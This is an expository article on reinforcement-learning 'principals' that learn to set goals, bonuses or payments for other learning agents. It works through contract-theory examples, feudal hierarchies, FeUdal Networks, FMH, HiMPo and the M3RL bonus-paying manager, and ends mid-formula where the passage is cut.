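# Reinforcement-learning principals that set incentives for learning agents

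## Principals, agents and the problem of setting rewards

A principal is a party that wants a task done and has to rely on others, its agents, to do it. It can influence them by changing what they gain from different actions, as a firm does when it pays commission on sales. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how to choose such incentives, which they call the principal-agent problem. Machine learning researchers now build versions in which both sides are programs. The agents learn to act, and the principal learns to set goals, bonuses or payments for them. Sometimes the principal stands for a real party, such as a navigation app that benefits when drivers try new routes. In other cases it is a convenient abstraction for the long-term welfare of a whole group, as Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues point out in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

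### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The usual model of its surroundings is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards.

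*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows how these pieces work together in a corridor of three cells. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1, and nothing happens after that. The discount factor γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the value of stepping right satisfies Q = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × Q, so Q is about 0.976. Stepping left first and then returning is worth about 0.79, so the best policy is to step right. An algorithm such as Q-learning estimates these values from experience, without being given the probabilities.

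A Markov game extends the model to several agents that act at the same time. The next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward. Garrido-Merchán notes that an agent trained as if it were alone faces a true Markov decision process only while the others' policies stay fixed. Once the others learn too, the agent's environment changes over time, a difficulty known as non-stationarity. This difficulty is especially strong for a principal that learns to set rewards, because its own choices cause much of the change.

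*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in an operational sense. A training signal gives a program an incentive for a behaviour if it locally raises the probability of that behaviour, whether or not the program reasons about its rewards.

### A contract for hidden effort

In the economists' basic model, the agent makes only one decision, and there is no sequence of states. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets it out as follows. The agent picks one of several actions and bears its cost. The action leads, partly by chance, to an outcome that has some value to the principal. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, so it has to attach payments to outcomes. A contract is a list of these payments, one for each outcome. Payments cannot be negative, a condition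 called limited liability. Both parties care only about expected amounts. One of the actions costs nothing, so the agent can always opt out without a loss. The parties' interests diverge because the principal benefits from the outcome while the agent bears the cost of producing it, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Ivanov and colleagues give a small numerical example in which the agent can work or shirk. Working costs the agent 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.9, while shirking costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.1. The principal gains 14/9 (about 1.56) from a success and nothing from a failure.

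With no contract, the agent shirks, because working would cost it 0.8 and earn it nothing. The good outcome still occurs one time in ten, so the principal earns 0.1 × 14/9, or about 0.156, on average.

Now suppose the principal pays x after a success and y after a failure. The agent is willing to work if

$$0.9x + 0.1y - 0.8 \;\geq\; 0.1x + 0.9y,$$

which simplifies to x − y ≥ 1. Only the gap between the two payments matters for effort, so any money paid after a failure is wasted. The cheapest contract that induces work is y = 0 and x = 1. Under it the agent expects 0.9 in payment, less 0.8 in effort, which leaves 0.1. Shirking would also bring it 0.1. The model assumes that an agent facing a tie chooses what the principal prefers, so it works. The principal's profit is

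$$0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{14}{9} - 1\right) = 0.5,$$

more than three times what it earned without a contract.

Work creates a total surplus of 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, but the principal keeps only 0.5. The other 0.1 goes to the agent because limited liability rules out fines. If fines were possible, the principal could pay 0.9 for a success and charge 0.1 for a failure. The difference would still be 1, so the agent would still work, but its expected gain would fall to zero and the principal would keep the full 0.6. The principal would also keep 0.6 if it could see the agent's action and pay exactly 0.8 for work.

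The tie at x = 1 makes the best contract fragile. If the principal offers 0.99, the agent expects 0.091 from working and 0.099 from shirking, so it shirks. The principal's profit then falls from 0.5 to about 0.057, which is worse than offering nothing. If the principal offers 1.01 instead, it loses less than 0.01 of profit. Dütting and colleagues defend the tie-breaking assumption on roughly this ground, that a small perturbation makes the agent strictly prefer the intended action. But a principal that has to learn the right payment from data loses far more by offering slightly too little than by offering slightly too much. Profit drops this sharply only if the agent responds exactly to tiny differences. An agent that responds noisily would shift its behaviour gradually as the payment changed.

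The same method works with more actions and outcomes. For each action, a linear program finds the cheapest payments under which the agent prefers that action to every other. The principal then compares the resulting profits and picks the most profitable action. No payment rule based on outcomes can make the agent prefer an action if a mixture of other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost to the agent.

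The best contract can also be counterintuitive. In the two-outcome example, it pays the agent a fixed share of the principal's reward, 9/14 or about 64%, and Dütting and colleagues note that a fixed share is always optimal with two outcomes. With three or more outcomes, a fixed share can be suboptimal. In one of their examples, it earns the principal at most 3, while a contract that pays only for the top outcome earns 3.5. In other cases, the optimal contract pays the agent less for a better result.

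All of this assumes that the principal knows the costs and probabilities and that the agent decides only once. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when either assumption fails. Ivanov and colleagues extend the example to two stages, where the first outcome determines where the second decision takes place.

### The two-level problem

In general form the principal has a policy ρ for setting incentives, and each agent i has a policy $\pi_i$ for acting. The principal solves

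$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^{p}_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^{i}_t\Big] \ \text{ for every agent } i,$$

where $r^p_t$ is the principal's reward at step t and $r^i_t$ is agent i's reward, including whatever the principal has added to it. The constraint requires each agent to play a best response, the policy with the highest expected return given the incentives and the other agents' behaviour. Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, write the problem this way for a Markov game in which each party sees only part of the state. In the effort example the inner problem was a comparison of two numbers and the outer problem was the choice of two payments.

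The principal's objective depends on the agents' behaviour, and incentives affect it mainly by changing that behaviour. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the principal values what the agents end up doing, and rewards are only a means of influencing it. A reward that describes the principal's wishes perfectly may therefore be a poor choice if a cruder one produces better behaviour. Giving rewards in this model also does not reduce the principal's payoff, whereas in the effort example every unit paid to the agent came out of the principal's profit. This difference greatly affects what the principal will choose.

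One way to solve the problem is to nest two training loops. The inner loop trains the agents until they have adapted to the current incentives, then the outer loop adjusts the incentives and the process repeats. Garrido-Merchán warns that the difference in speed between the two loops is part of the problem's definition. If both sides update at the same rate, neither commits first, and they are playing a different game with a different solution. In practice, the principal may also lack a formula for how agents will respond. Agarwal and colleagues treat the response as a black box. They try a set of rewards, let the agents adapt, and measure a noisy sample of the result.

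Neighbouring fields use variations of the same structure. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), the principal commits to a rule that maps the agents' actions to subsidies or taxes, and it has to learn their private preferences while it steers them. Under limited liability the principal could not impose the taxes, and under hidden action it could not base the rule on actions. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) extends contract theory to principals and agents that all learn while they interact repeatedly. An agent still in training has not yet found its best response, so in this setting the best-response constraint describes at most where the agents may end up.

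### Shared rewards, central training and hand-written rewards

The most common way to get programs to cooperate is for the designer to give every agent the same reward function, which requires no principal. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) describes this as the standard cooperative model. Sharing a reward function removes the conflict of interest, but the agents still have to coordinate.

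A game in Garrido-Merchán shows that agents with identical rewards can still settle on a poor outcome. Two agents each choose action A, B or C and receive the same payoff: 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 4 if both choose C. If one chooses A and the other B, both lose 20. Any other mismatch gives both 0. Early in training, each agent's partner chooses more or less at random, so A yields −3.33 on average, B −4.67 and C 1.33. Both agents therefore drift to C and receive 4, although both would get 10 if they chose A. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, add that with many agents it becomes hard to tell from one common reward whose action earned it. They give this as one reason to put a manager over the agents and reward each one separately.

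Centralised training concerns what information the learning algorithm may use. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) sorts methods by whether training and action are central or local, and reports that central training followed by local action is the most common arrangement. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the algorithm may use the policies of all agents or an estimate of their joint value during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own history. Centralised training does not determine what the agents are rewarded for, and a system can combine it with a principal. Ivanov and colleagues train their principal with full access to the agents' learning problem, then test it against agents whose learning problem it cannot access.

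A principal is useful for that second step. Whoever controls the training of every agent can change their rewards freely. When the agents belong to different owners, nobody has this control, and an outside party can only offer the agents incentives.

Hand-written rewards come closest to the two-level problem, because a programmer who writes a reward function is already acting as a principal and running the outer loop manually. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) draws on accounts from eight teams that had trained driving systems, all of which had written a weighted sum of features and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A learned principal automates this search. It can also observe the current state and the agents' past conduct and change its offer in the middle of a task, which a fixed formula cannot easily do.

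### Goals, bonuses and payments

Learned principals differ in how much of the agent's reward they control. At one extreme, the principal defines it. In Ahilan and Dayan's system, a manager sends each worker a message, and a fixed rule turns the message into a reward function. With three objects in a room, for instance, there might be three messages, each rewarding the worker for being close to one of the objects. The worker has no competing preference for the manager to overcome, although it may still receive some direct penalties for acting. Setting the goal does not reduce the manager's own reward, and its only difficulty is choosing the right goal.

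Shu and Tian (2018), in *M3RL*, start from workers that already want something. Worker i attaches a utility $u_{ig}$ to each goal g, and the manager can assign it one goal together with a bonus b. On reaching goal g the worker receives

$$u_{ig} + b \ \text{ if } g \text{ is the assigned goal}, \qquad u_{ig} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The manager receives the value of an assigned goal, minus the worker's bonus, only when the worker reaches the goal. In one environment, a worker values its favourite resource at 1 and the rest at 0, the manager values every resource collected under contract at 3, and the bonus can be 1 or 2. A bonus of 1 only equals the value the worker places on its favourite resource, while a bonus of 2 exceeds it and leaves the manager with 1. The manager does not know the workers' preferences or abilities, so it has to infer them from their behaviour.

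The contract in the effort example sets a payment for each outcome the principal can observe, without assigning a goal. The agent chooses its own action, and its response depends on its costs and hidden effort. In simple cases, such a contract is hard to distinguish from a bonus, since "1 per success" could equally be a bonus for the goal of succeeding. The difference is clearer when there are many outcomes, each with its own payment, or when the outcome is only weak evidence of what the agent did.

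Under all of these arrangements, a group may look like a team with a common purpose without being one. Ahilan and Dayan acknowledge this, aiming for behaviour that is "apparently cooperative, from the perspective of an outside observer" who looks only at how well the task goes. In one of their tasks, a speaker knows which landmark a listener should reach, but only the listener can move. Under a shared reward, both gain when the listener gets close to the correct landmark. Under their scheme, the speaker is the manager, and the listener gains by approaching whichever landmark the speaker names. The two versions produce the same behaviour as long as the speaker names the correct landmark. If it names the wrong one, a listener that shares the task reward loses by going there, while a managed listener receives its full reward even though the task fails.

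## Feudal hierarchies: managers that set workers' goals

The rule that a worker earns its full reward for meeting the manager's goal, even when the task fails, dates from *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993). Dayan and Hinton wanted to speed up Q-learning, which is slow when a program must find a distant goal one small step at a time. They arranged the learner as a hierarchy in which managers set tasks for the managers below them and only the lowest level acts in the world. They modelled it on a feudal estate because that is an extreme form of control, in which each manager can reward and punish its subordinates as it sees fit and answers to its own superior in the same way.

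### Reward hiding and information hiding

Under reward hiding, one of the scheme's two principles, a manager rewards a subordinate for carrying out its order, whether or not the order helps the manager satisfy its own superior. A subordinate that misses its goal gets no reward, even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's own goal. Reward hiding helps early in training, because the lower levels can get good at small tasks before the program has ever completed the large one.

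Information hiding limits what each level knows. A subordinate does not know what order its manager received, and a manager does not see how a subordinate carried out an order. The manager only needs to know whether the order succeeded and what it cost, so each level has a much smaller problem to learn.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that such a system has to work out both which step caused a bad result and whether the manager chose a poor goal or the worker failed to reach a good one. Reward hiding solves the second problem for the worker by rewarding it only for reaching the goal it was given. For the manager, Dayan and Hinton updated its estimate of an order's value only when the levels below had obeyed the order, so poor execution did not count against a good order.

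"Feudal Reinforcement Learning" tested the scheme on a maze with a barrier and a hidden goal. The program divided the maze into quarters and kept quartering each region down to single squares, with a manager for every region at every level. A middle-level manager could order a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or a search for the goal inside the current one. The top manager could only order a search, and the lowest level could only move. Each manager learned Q-values for its possible orders, given the location and the order it had received.

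In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal program was slower than standard Q-learning at first and much faster later. It wasted many early moves because they did not carry out the managers' orders, and it had to learn which orders were impossible. Later it could select a distant region as the goal's probable location and go straight there. The pattern was similar after the experimenters moved the goal. The program was slow to stop searching the old location, but it had already learned to move around the maze. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either program and advised caution in interpreting the results.

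They also identified several drawbacks. Every subordinate has to learn every task its manager might set, including useless ones, so the method suits environments where the tasks change. The borders between regions can lead to poor routes, and in one square the program learned to go north when south was better. Their most serious concern was that a manager sees only the region the agent is in, while the agent's future also depends on its exact position. The manager's problem is therefore no longer a Markov decision process and may be impossible to solve.

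The manager also faces a non-stationary environment, because the same order begins to have different results as its subordinates improve. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) summarises a proof by Carvalho, Melo and Santos that Q-learning still converges, with probability 1, to the correct solution at every level. They first show that the levels depend on each other smoothly, and then that Q-learning converges in an environment that changes but eventually settles. The proof concerns the limit of training, so in practice a manager may still discard a good order long before its subordinates have learned to carry it out.

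### Goals as learned directions

In the maze, the designers drew the regions that served as goals. Video games come with no such map, so *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes a manager that learns its own goals. The system is a neural network with two parts. The manager converts what it sees at step t into a list of numbers, the state $s_t$, and sets a goal $g_t$, a direction in the space of such lists. The worker chooses the moves in the game and should shift the state in that direction over the next c steps, where c was 10 in the experiments.

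The worker's reward for following goals is

$$r^{I}_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big).$$

For each of the last c steps, the formula takes the cosine of the angle between the change in state since that step and the direction the manager set at the time. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose c is 2, the state is a position on a map, and the manager set the direction to east both times. A worker that went north and then the same distance east has moved east since the previous step, which gives 1, and north-east since the step before that, which gives about 0.71. Its reward is the average, about 0.85.

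Directions are more practical goals than destinations because a worker can usually move the state some way in a given direction but may be unable to reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many situations. When Vezhnevets and colleagues replaced directions with absolute destinations, performance fell significantly.

The manager learns only from the game's score. Training moves a goal towards the direction in which the state actually went if the return that followed was better than expected, and away from it if the return was worse. This method assumes that the worker roughly follows the direction it receives, and the worker's reward makes that assumption more accurate as training proceeds.

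The largest change from the 1993 scheme is the worker's reward. The worker maximises $R + \alpha R^{I}$, where $R$ is the return from the game's score, $R^{I}$ is the return from following goals, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Because $R$ is included, the worker can gain by deviating from a bad goal. A higher $\alpha$ makes it follow goals more closely. A version with complete reward hiding, where the worker received only $R^{I}$, did better than most of the other altered versions but worse than the full system. The best weight depended on the game. In Gravitar and Amidar, higher $\alpha$ went with higher scores, while in some other games the best value was below 1.

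The system did best in games where rewards come late. In Montezuma's Revenge, it solved the first room in fewer than 200 million steps and eventually scored up to 2,600 points. An ordinary recurrent network needed more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points and then made no progress until about 900 million. Two of the manager's learned goals, a ladder and a key, matched goals that earlier researchers had chosen by hand. The ordinary network did better in Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. All these results are averages over the best five agents from a large set of runs with random settings, so they describe well-tuned systems.

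*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes this architecture as delegation inside a single agent and argues that the manager's policy can remain useful when the details of the worker change. In an experiment that supports this, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the system with every action repeated four times, then continued training without the repeats, so that each action had a smaller effect. The transferred system did better than both a system trained from scratch and an ordinary network transferred in the same way.

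### Many workers under one manager

In both of these systems, only one worker acts at a time. Ahilan and Dayan call this the problem of "too many chiefs". Their Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies (FMH) give one manager several workers that act simultaneously, each with its own observations. The hierarchy is a tree in which every worker reports to one manager, though FMH also allows a worker to have several managers if the links never form a loop, since a loop could feed rewards back on themselves. The designers choose a top manager that sees information about the whole task, and lower agents that see less but can act. FMH allows more than two levels, but all the experiments use two.

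Only the top manager receives the task reward. Each worker observes the message that sets its reward function, so it can compute its reward locally. Each agent learns with an ordinary single-agent algorithm, using only its own observations and actions.

This arrangement reduces non-stationarity because a worker can learn to reach a named landmark even while the manager is still naming the wrong ones. As the worker learns, its response to each message becomes more predictable, making the manager's problem easier. At first, however, workers cannot reach any goal, and a manager that learned from their failures would underrate the goals that take longest to learn. Ahilan and Dayan therefore train the workers first. During this stage, the manager sends messages but does not learn from the results, so it tries all the goals about equally often.

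An untrained manager also tends to change its message at every step, which gives a worker no time to reach any goal. The designers therefore make the manager repeat each message for several steps.

FMH helps with scaling mainly by giving each worker its own reward, so the worker does not have to work out its contribution to a shared one. FMH also has no central component that must process every agent's observations and actions, which would become harder as the team grows.

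Coordination becomes the manager's job, which Ahilan and Dayan illustrate with a small game. Players X and Y each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices differ. The table lists X's payoff first.

| | Y chooses A | Y chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **X chooses A** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **X chooses B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

There are two good outcomes, and neither player knows which one the other expects. If both choose at random, each earns 0.5 on average. If X is the manager, it can send Y a goal before they choose. Under the goal $g_A$, Y earns 1 for choosing A and 0 for choosing B, whatever X does. X's payoffs stay the same.

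| After $g_A$ | Y chooses A | Y chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **X chooses A** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **X chooses B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Y now does better with A in both rows, so it chooses A. X can predict this and chooses B, so both earn 1. The goal $g_B$ leads to the other good outcome in the same way. With N players, the manager needs to send N − 1 goals.

### The landmark experiments

The main test is the speaker-and-listener task, with the speaker as manager. Ahilan and Dayan compared FMH with two methods in which all agents share the task reward. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains each agent separately and is also the learning algorithm inside FMH. MADDPG, its multi-agent version, trains each agent using a component that receives every agent's observations and actions.

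Training lasted 100,000 episodes of 25 steps. FMH trained only its workers for the first 10,000 episodes and held each message for 8 steps. The table gives the average reward per episode at the end of training, divided by the number of listeners. The reward is the negative distance to the target, so values closer to zero are better. The last column gives the reward for an agent that ignores the target and moves to the centre of the landmarks.

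| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

With one listener and three landmarks, FMH and MADDPG perform almost equally well, but MADDPG needs less than half as many episodes (24,000 against 56,000). With six landmarks, MADDPG is still slightly ahead. FMH overtakes MADDPG as the task grows further. With five listeners, MADDPG is only slightly better than going to the centre, and with ten it is worse, while FMH's performance drops little.

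With 12 landmarks, neither FMH nor MADDPG had converged, so the gap of about 8 points might have narrowed or widened with more training. The five-listener comparison is more reliable because both methods had levelled off. With ten listeners, MADDPG had levelled off but FMH had not, and Ahilan and Dayan used only three runs for MADDPG, compared with ten everywhere else.

In variations on the 12-landmark task, FMH did about as well as MADDPG when the manager could change its message at every step. Repeating each message once produced a large improvement. Repetition did not help MADDPG, so the gain came from combining managed rewards with stable goals. Training the workers first helped less, and FMH still beat both alternatives without it. The order of learning also fits this explanation. The worker improved first, then the manager's messages became more consistent within an episode, and soon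 afterwards the manager's probability of naming the correct landmark rose to 1.

In the second task, three agents have to cover three green landmarks and ignore three blue ones, but only an immobile speaker can see the colours. The agents are large, and each loses 1 point in a collision. After 150,000 episodes, FMH covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG. Agents trained with MADDPG and DDPG collided over four times as often as those trained with FMH.

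The way penalties are assigned may also explain the collision result. Under FMH, only the agents that collide receive the penalty, whereas under the other two methods the whole team shares it. An individual penalty is much easier to learn from, and a designer could introduce one without a manager. The experiment changes the penalty and the hierarchy together, so it cannot show how much of the safer movement came from the hierarchy.

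A variation with one light, fast worker gives better evidence of what the manager itself learned. Ahilan and Dayan trained the system on random layouts, then tested it on layouts with two targets nearby and one far away. The manager sent the fast worker to the far target every time, so it had learned about its workers' abilities even though nobody had labelled one as fast.

### How much of a principal-agent problem this is

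Ahilan and Dayan write that the manager must "learn to solve the principal-agent problem" of setting goals for its workers. Their system resembles that problem because the manager has the objective and can influence the workers only through their rewards. It lacks the features that make the economists' version difficult, namely agents who dislike effort, actions the principal can't observe, and payments that cost the principal money. In the landmark task, a fixed rule measures exactly how far the worker is from its assigned landmark, and the worker has no competing preference.

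The small game depends on the same assumption, because the goal $g_A$ replaces Y's payoffs entirely. Suppose Y keeps its original payoffs and the manager can only add b when Y chooses A. If X chooses A, Y then earns b from A and 1 from B. If X chooses B, Y earns 1 + b from A and 0 from B. Choosing A is best for Y in both cases only if b is greater than 1. With a smaller b, both of the original good outcomes remain stable, and the added reward no longer guarantees the one the manager chose. To find this threshold, the manager would have to know Y's payoffs, which is a problem when workers have preferences it does not know. If b came out of the manager's own reward, guaranteeing the outcome would also leave it with a negative net reward.

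Only the collision penalties give FMH workers an interest of their own. The manager's reward does not include these penalties, so the manager might prefer that a worker risk a collision to reach its target, while the worker might prefer to keep its distance. The manager cannot offer a larger reward for a difficult target, because its messages change the target but not the size of the reward. It can only assign another worker. Since FMH agents both covered more targets and collided less, the conflict was probably mild. Ahilan and Dayan take a more modest position here than in their introduction. They acknowledge that their reward hiding is incomplete in this case, and they suggest principal-agent theory as a framework for cases in which the two parties' objectives diverge.

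A second limit is that the designers supply the goals. In the landmark task, a listener under MADDPG has to discover what the speaker's signals mean from a reward that depends only on the true target, whereas from the first episode a listener under FMH has a reward tied to the message. Part of FMH's advantage therefore comes from task knowledge that the shared-reward methods never received. Ahilan and Dayan state this condition in their abstract, saying that the result holds "given an adequate set of subgoals from which to choose".

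Ahilan and Dayan also fixed the hierarchy in advance, based on what each agent could see. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, they suggest using learned goals like those in FeUdal Networks, particularly for tasks where the designer has only raw images to work from. They think the most important question is how agents can develop and agree on a language for setting goals, and they leave open how complex hierarchies should form. In the full paper, they also ask how a manager could encourage workers to pass on information, and how it could learn to allocate money or computing power among them.

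### Deeper and changing hierarchies

*TAG* (Paolo, Benechehab and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the question of fixed hierarchies by allowing any number of levels. The paper describes FMH as the closest predecessor and criticises its two levels and one-way flow of goals. In TAG, each level treats the one below as its environment, observes messages from it, and acts by changing what the agents below observe. In the paper's experiments, the lowest agents earn the environment's reward, and each higher agent earns the sum of the rewards below it.

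Four agents had to spread out over an area without colliding. Two systems with three levels matched a hand-written rule that sent each agent to its target by the shortest path. Systems with two levels did worse, and two of the methods without a hierarchy took longer to reach the two-level systems' performance. The results suggest that depth can help, but they are not evidence about incentives, because the upper levels in TAG give information and never change a lower agent's reward, so they are not principals. Paolo and colleagues also had to choose the number of levels and the connections themselves.

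In *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025) let the hierarchy change during a task. Their system, HiMPo, can place a layer of sub-managers between the manager and the workers, each responsible for part of the space. A robot that moves into another part gets a new sub-manager. In an exploration task with seven robots, this arrangement scored 121, compared with 82 when the initial groups stayed fixed and 96 when a single manager oversaw all the robots. The designers chose the grouping rule. Marzi and colleagues note that a system could also learn the grouping, which would require more computation and training data, but they did not try this.

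Roles can form without an appointed manager. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) measures how strongly each agent's action depends on every other agent's state. It treats one agent as another's leader if the first has more net influence on the group. Leaders affect what other agents do but do not set their rewards, and the method offers no way to learn which agent should control incentives.

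### Learned goals and the return of reward hiding

Several systems from 2026 still start from goals a designer chose. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026), the manager indicates whether a drone or a ground carrier should take an order, and the worker picks the vehicle. The worker earns a shared reward for the overall result, plus a bonus if its choice matches the manager's and a penalty if it does not. FeUdal Networks also combined a reward for the overall result with one for following the manager, but its goals were learned directions rather than two fixed options.

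Other papers keep the two levels but drop the incentive. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) starts from feudal learning because each of its environments has a fixed set of goals, but it trains the lower level to imitate examples and uses reinforcement learning only to choose goals. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), every agent has an upper policy that learns to choose a nearby point as the goal and a controller that steers the agent there safely. The designers decided that goals would be positions, and no agent manages another.

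HiMPo goes further, since its goals are lists of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance. This creates a difficulty that FMH avoided. If nobody has defined what a goal means, nobody can write a rule that checks whether a worker has reached it. An earlier system, *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023), had already reported trouble in training all the levels of such a hierarchy together. Marzi and colleagues respond by deriving the worker's reward from the manager's results. In the two-level version, when the manager sends worker w a goal and leaves it in place for K steps, the worker's reward at each step is

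$$r^w = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V(o') - V(o)\,\big].$$

Here r is the environment reward from the worker's actions over the K steps, V is the manager's estimate of future reward, and o and o′ are the manager's observations at the beginning and end of those steps. The worker never receives r directly. The expression in brackets is the manager's advantage, the amount by which the outcome exceeded its estimate.

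HiMPo's reward hiding is weaker than Dayan and Hinton's. Under their rule, a worker that carries out a bad order still earns its reward, whereas a HiMPo worker that follows a bad goal to a bad result earns a negative reward, because the manager did worse than expected. Designers no longer have to write a reward function for each goal, but the worker's reward again mixes its own performance with the quality of the manager's decision.

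Marzi and colleagues prove that maximising these rewards also maximises the agents' return from the environment. The proof assumes that the other levels stay fixed while one level learns, that later rewards count almost as much as early ones, and that goals do not last too long. In the experiments all the levels learn at once, so the evidence that the method works in that setting is empirical.

Their most informative experiment is a foraging game with ten agents. An agent can eat a resource, which raises its own reward immediately, or deliver it to a fixed place, which makes the episode last longer and can bring every agent more reward in the end. A single manager sets a new goal for each agent every five steps. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over eight runs for three ways of rewarding the workers.

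| Workers' reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's advantage | 1467 ± 183 | 1221 ± 138 | 1168 ± 155 |
| Advantage plus environment reward | 1682 ± 290 | 768 ± 435 | 381 ± 12 |
| Environment reward only | 565 ± 217 | 446 ± 9 | 375 ± 14 |

In the easy version, letting workers see the environment's reward did no harm and may have helped. In the hard version, it cut the return by two thirds, almost to the level of workers with no managed reward. In the exploration task with seven robots, the three schemes performed about the same, scoring 121, 117 and 117.

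These results help to explain why FeUdal Networks benefited from showing the worker the game's score. The manager and worker sought the same points, so the score gave the worker useful extra information. In the foraging game, the immediate reward for eating competes with the longer-term benefit of delivering, so a worker that sees the reward for eating has a reason to ignore the manager. Hiding the environment's reward is most valuable when the worker's interests would otherwise conflict with the manager's plan. Only the workers' designer can hide it, however. A manager whose workers belong to someone else has to offer them enough to outweigh their existing interests.

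## Managers that pay bonuses to self-interested workers

Shu and Tian train a manager to make such offers. Their system is called M3RL, short for Mind-aware Multi-agent Management Reinforcement Learning. A worker's "mind" consists of its preferences, skills and current goal. A contract pairs a goal with a bonus, and the manager can change a worker's contract during the task.

For each contracted goal, the manager gains the goal's value, $v_g$, minus the bonus, $b$. It tries to maximise the discounted sum of these gains over the whole team.

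In the economists' effort example, the principal could not see the agent's action. Here the manager can see every action, but not what the worker wants or can do. The manager also sees whether a worker signs a contract, but can't be sure that the worker is pursuing the goal until the worker reaches it.

### One worker's choice

In Resource Collection, the simpler of M3RL's two test environments, workers dig up coloured blocks on a map. Suppose a worker's favourite blocks are red and it can dig up both red and blue. As given earlier, a favourite block is worth 1 to the worker, any contracted block is worth 3 to the manager, and the bonus is 1 or 2. The possible contracts then have the following outcomes.

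| Contract | Red is worth | Blue is worth | Worker pursues | Manager's gain per contracted block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, bonus 1 | 2 | 0 | Red | 2 |
| Red, bonus 2 | 3 | 0 | Red | 1 |
| Blue, bonus 1 | 1 | 1 | Either | 2 if blue, 0 if red |
| Blue, bonus 2 | 1 | 2 | Blue | 1 |

Red blocks are cheaper because the worker already likes them. This worker would collect red blocks without a contract, but the manager still has to pay for them because only contracted blocks count. In the effort example, by contrast, the principal also profited from successes it had not paid for. The right bonus also depends on the goal, since a bonus of 2 is wasteful for red blocks but necessary for blue ones.

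A rational worker that cannot dig up red blocks would compare expected returns, find that red's is zero, and accept a bonus of 1 for blue. Shu and Tian considered this rule but, for realism, had their workers compare what they would receive on reaching each goal and ignore their chances of getting there. Their worker therefore still counts red as 1 even though it cannot dig it up, and the manager has to pay 2 to be sure of blue. The manager gains 1 per block instead of the 2 it would gain with a rational worker.

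The same rule makes workers accept contracts they cannot fulfil. If the manager offers this worker a bonus for red, the worker accepts, walks to a red block and fails to dig it up. The manager pays the bonus only on success, so it pays nothing, but it loses the blue blocks the worker could have collected in the meantime.

In a harder version, workers value each goal at 0 to 3, the manager values a block at 5, and bonuses run from 1 to 4. A worker that values red at 3 and blue at 1 will switch to blue for a bonus of 3, which leaves the manager with 2. If the worker valued blue at 0, it would need a bonus of 4, which would leave the manager with 1. The manager therefore has to estimate both which goal a worker prefers and how strongly.

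### How the manager models its workers

M3RL keeps a table of success rates for each worker, which Shu and Tian call its performance history. Each entry, ρ, estimates the probability that the worker reaches a given goal within a given number of steps after signing, for a given bonus. When a signed contract ends, the system updates the matching entry:

$$\rho \leftarrow 0.9\,\rho + 0.1\,z,$$

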